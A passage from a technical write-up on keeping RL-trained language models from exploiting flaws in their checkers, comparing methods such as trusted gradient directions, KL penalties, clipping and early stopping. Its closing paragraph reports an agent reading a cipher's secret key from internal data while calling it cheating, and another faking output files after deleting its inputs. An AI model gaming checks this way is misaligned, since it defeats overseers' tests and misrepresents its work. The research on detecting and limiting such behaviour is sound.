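| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization failed, although it had done very well in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. They had warned that it might lead a policy into broad, flat regions of wrong answers, and a loophole that works on many problems could create such a region.

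Unlike a limit on the distance of each update, a limit on direction also holds for the total change. If every update lies within the trusted directions, so does the sum of any number of updates. The distance along those directions is still unlimited, however, and the guarantee applies only if the optimizer follows the projected gradient. Adam rescales each parameter separately, which can turn an update away from the trusted directions.

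The results are promising, but they come from one model and one kind of loophole, with no repeated runs. With 5 or 10 trusted directions, the policy went 200 steps without exploiting the loophole, and with one direction it went 400. If the stated batch size counts individual answers, two passes through the problems take about 190 steps, so the table stops just before the 200-step mark.

The method discards most of the gradient, which could slow training, and these smaller steps may partly explain its results. In Li and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited the checker much less at a lower learning rate. Comparing the method with ordinary training at a lower learning rate would separate the effect of the update's direction from the effect of training speed. The method also needs clean examples, which the other methods did not have. Its limit therefore depends on data that people trust,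 but a weight change that helps on clean examples might still help the policy use a loophole.

### What still limits the policy

Most recipes that drop the total-distance penalty still limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the samples. They use methods such as clipping, DPPO's threshold or IcePop. Kimi's recipe removes the gradient for any token whose log-ratio falls outside a given interval.

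Much of the current research is also on per-update limits. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* proposes a penalty on distance from the sampling policy that grows with the size of a token's advantage. It did better than a plain KL penalty towards the sampling policy in all six experiments. Both penalties use a moving reference, so neither limits total drift. The same is true of TMax's DPPO threshold of 0.1, which allows a token's probability to rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in about ten updates.

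The length of the run also limits how far the policy drifts. Ivison and colleagues trained most models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps on Terminal-Bench Lite, which is easier than Terminal-Bench 2.1. They then kept the checkpoint that scored best. This is early stopping based on a measure separate from the training tests. It protects against exploiting weaknesses in the training tests to the extent that the benchmark's tests don't share them.

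Pass-or-fail training also used to slow down by itself, because groups in which every answer passes have no gradient. DAPO prevents this by sampling until the batch contains only prompts with both passing and failing answers, and TMax does something similar. This lets training continue at full strength on the remaining problems, but it takes more computation. With an easier set of terminal tasks, Ivison and colleagues found that each step near the end of training generated seven times as many attempts as the batch needed.

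GLM-5's developers brought back a pull towards earlier policies as a separate final stage. The model generates answers to prompts from earlier stages, and each token's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where the teacher is the checkpoint from the end of the relevant stage. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this is minus the per-token KL divergence from the teacher, apart from small differences between the engines. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely.

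The final stage is meant to recover skills that later stages damaged. Its teachers include checkpoints already trained with reinforcement learning, so if a policy learned to exploit a checker in an earlier stage, the final stage could restore that exploit along with the skills.

Developers can measure distance from the initial policy without penalizing it. Lambert notes that practitioners watch this distance during training, and that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Measuring it requires keeping a copy of the initial policy, which Aryabhata 2's developers had no room for during training.

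The remaining protection is to examine what the policy does. Ivison and colleagues lightly checked the trained 9-billion-parameter model's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was asked to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's internal data, described this as cheating and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, so judged by score alone they would have looked like ordinary failures.
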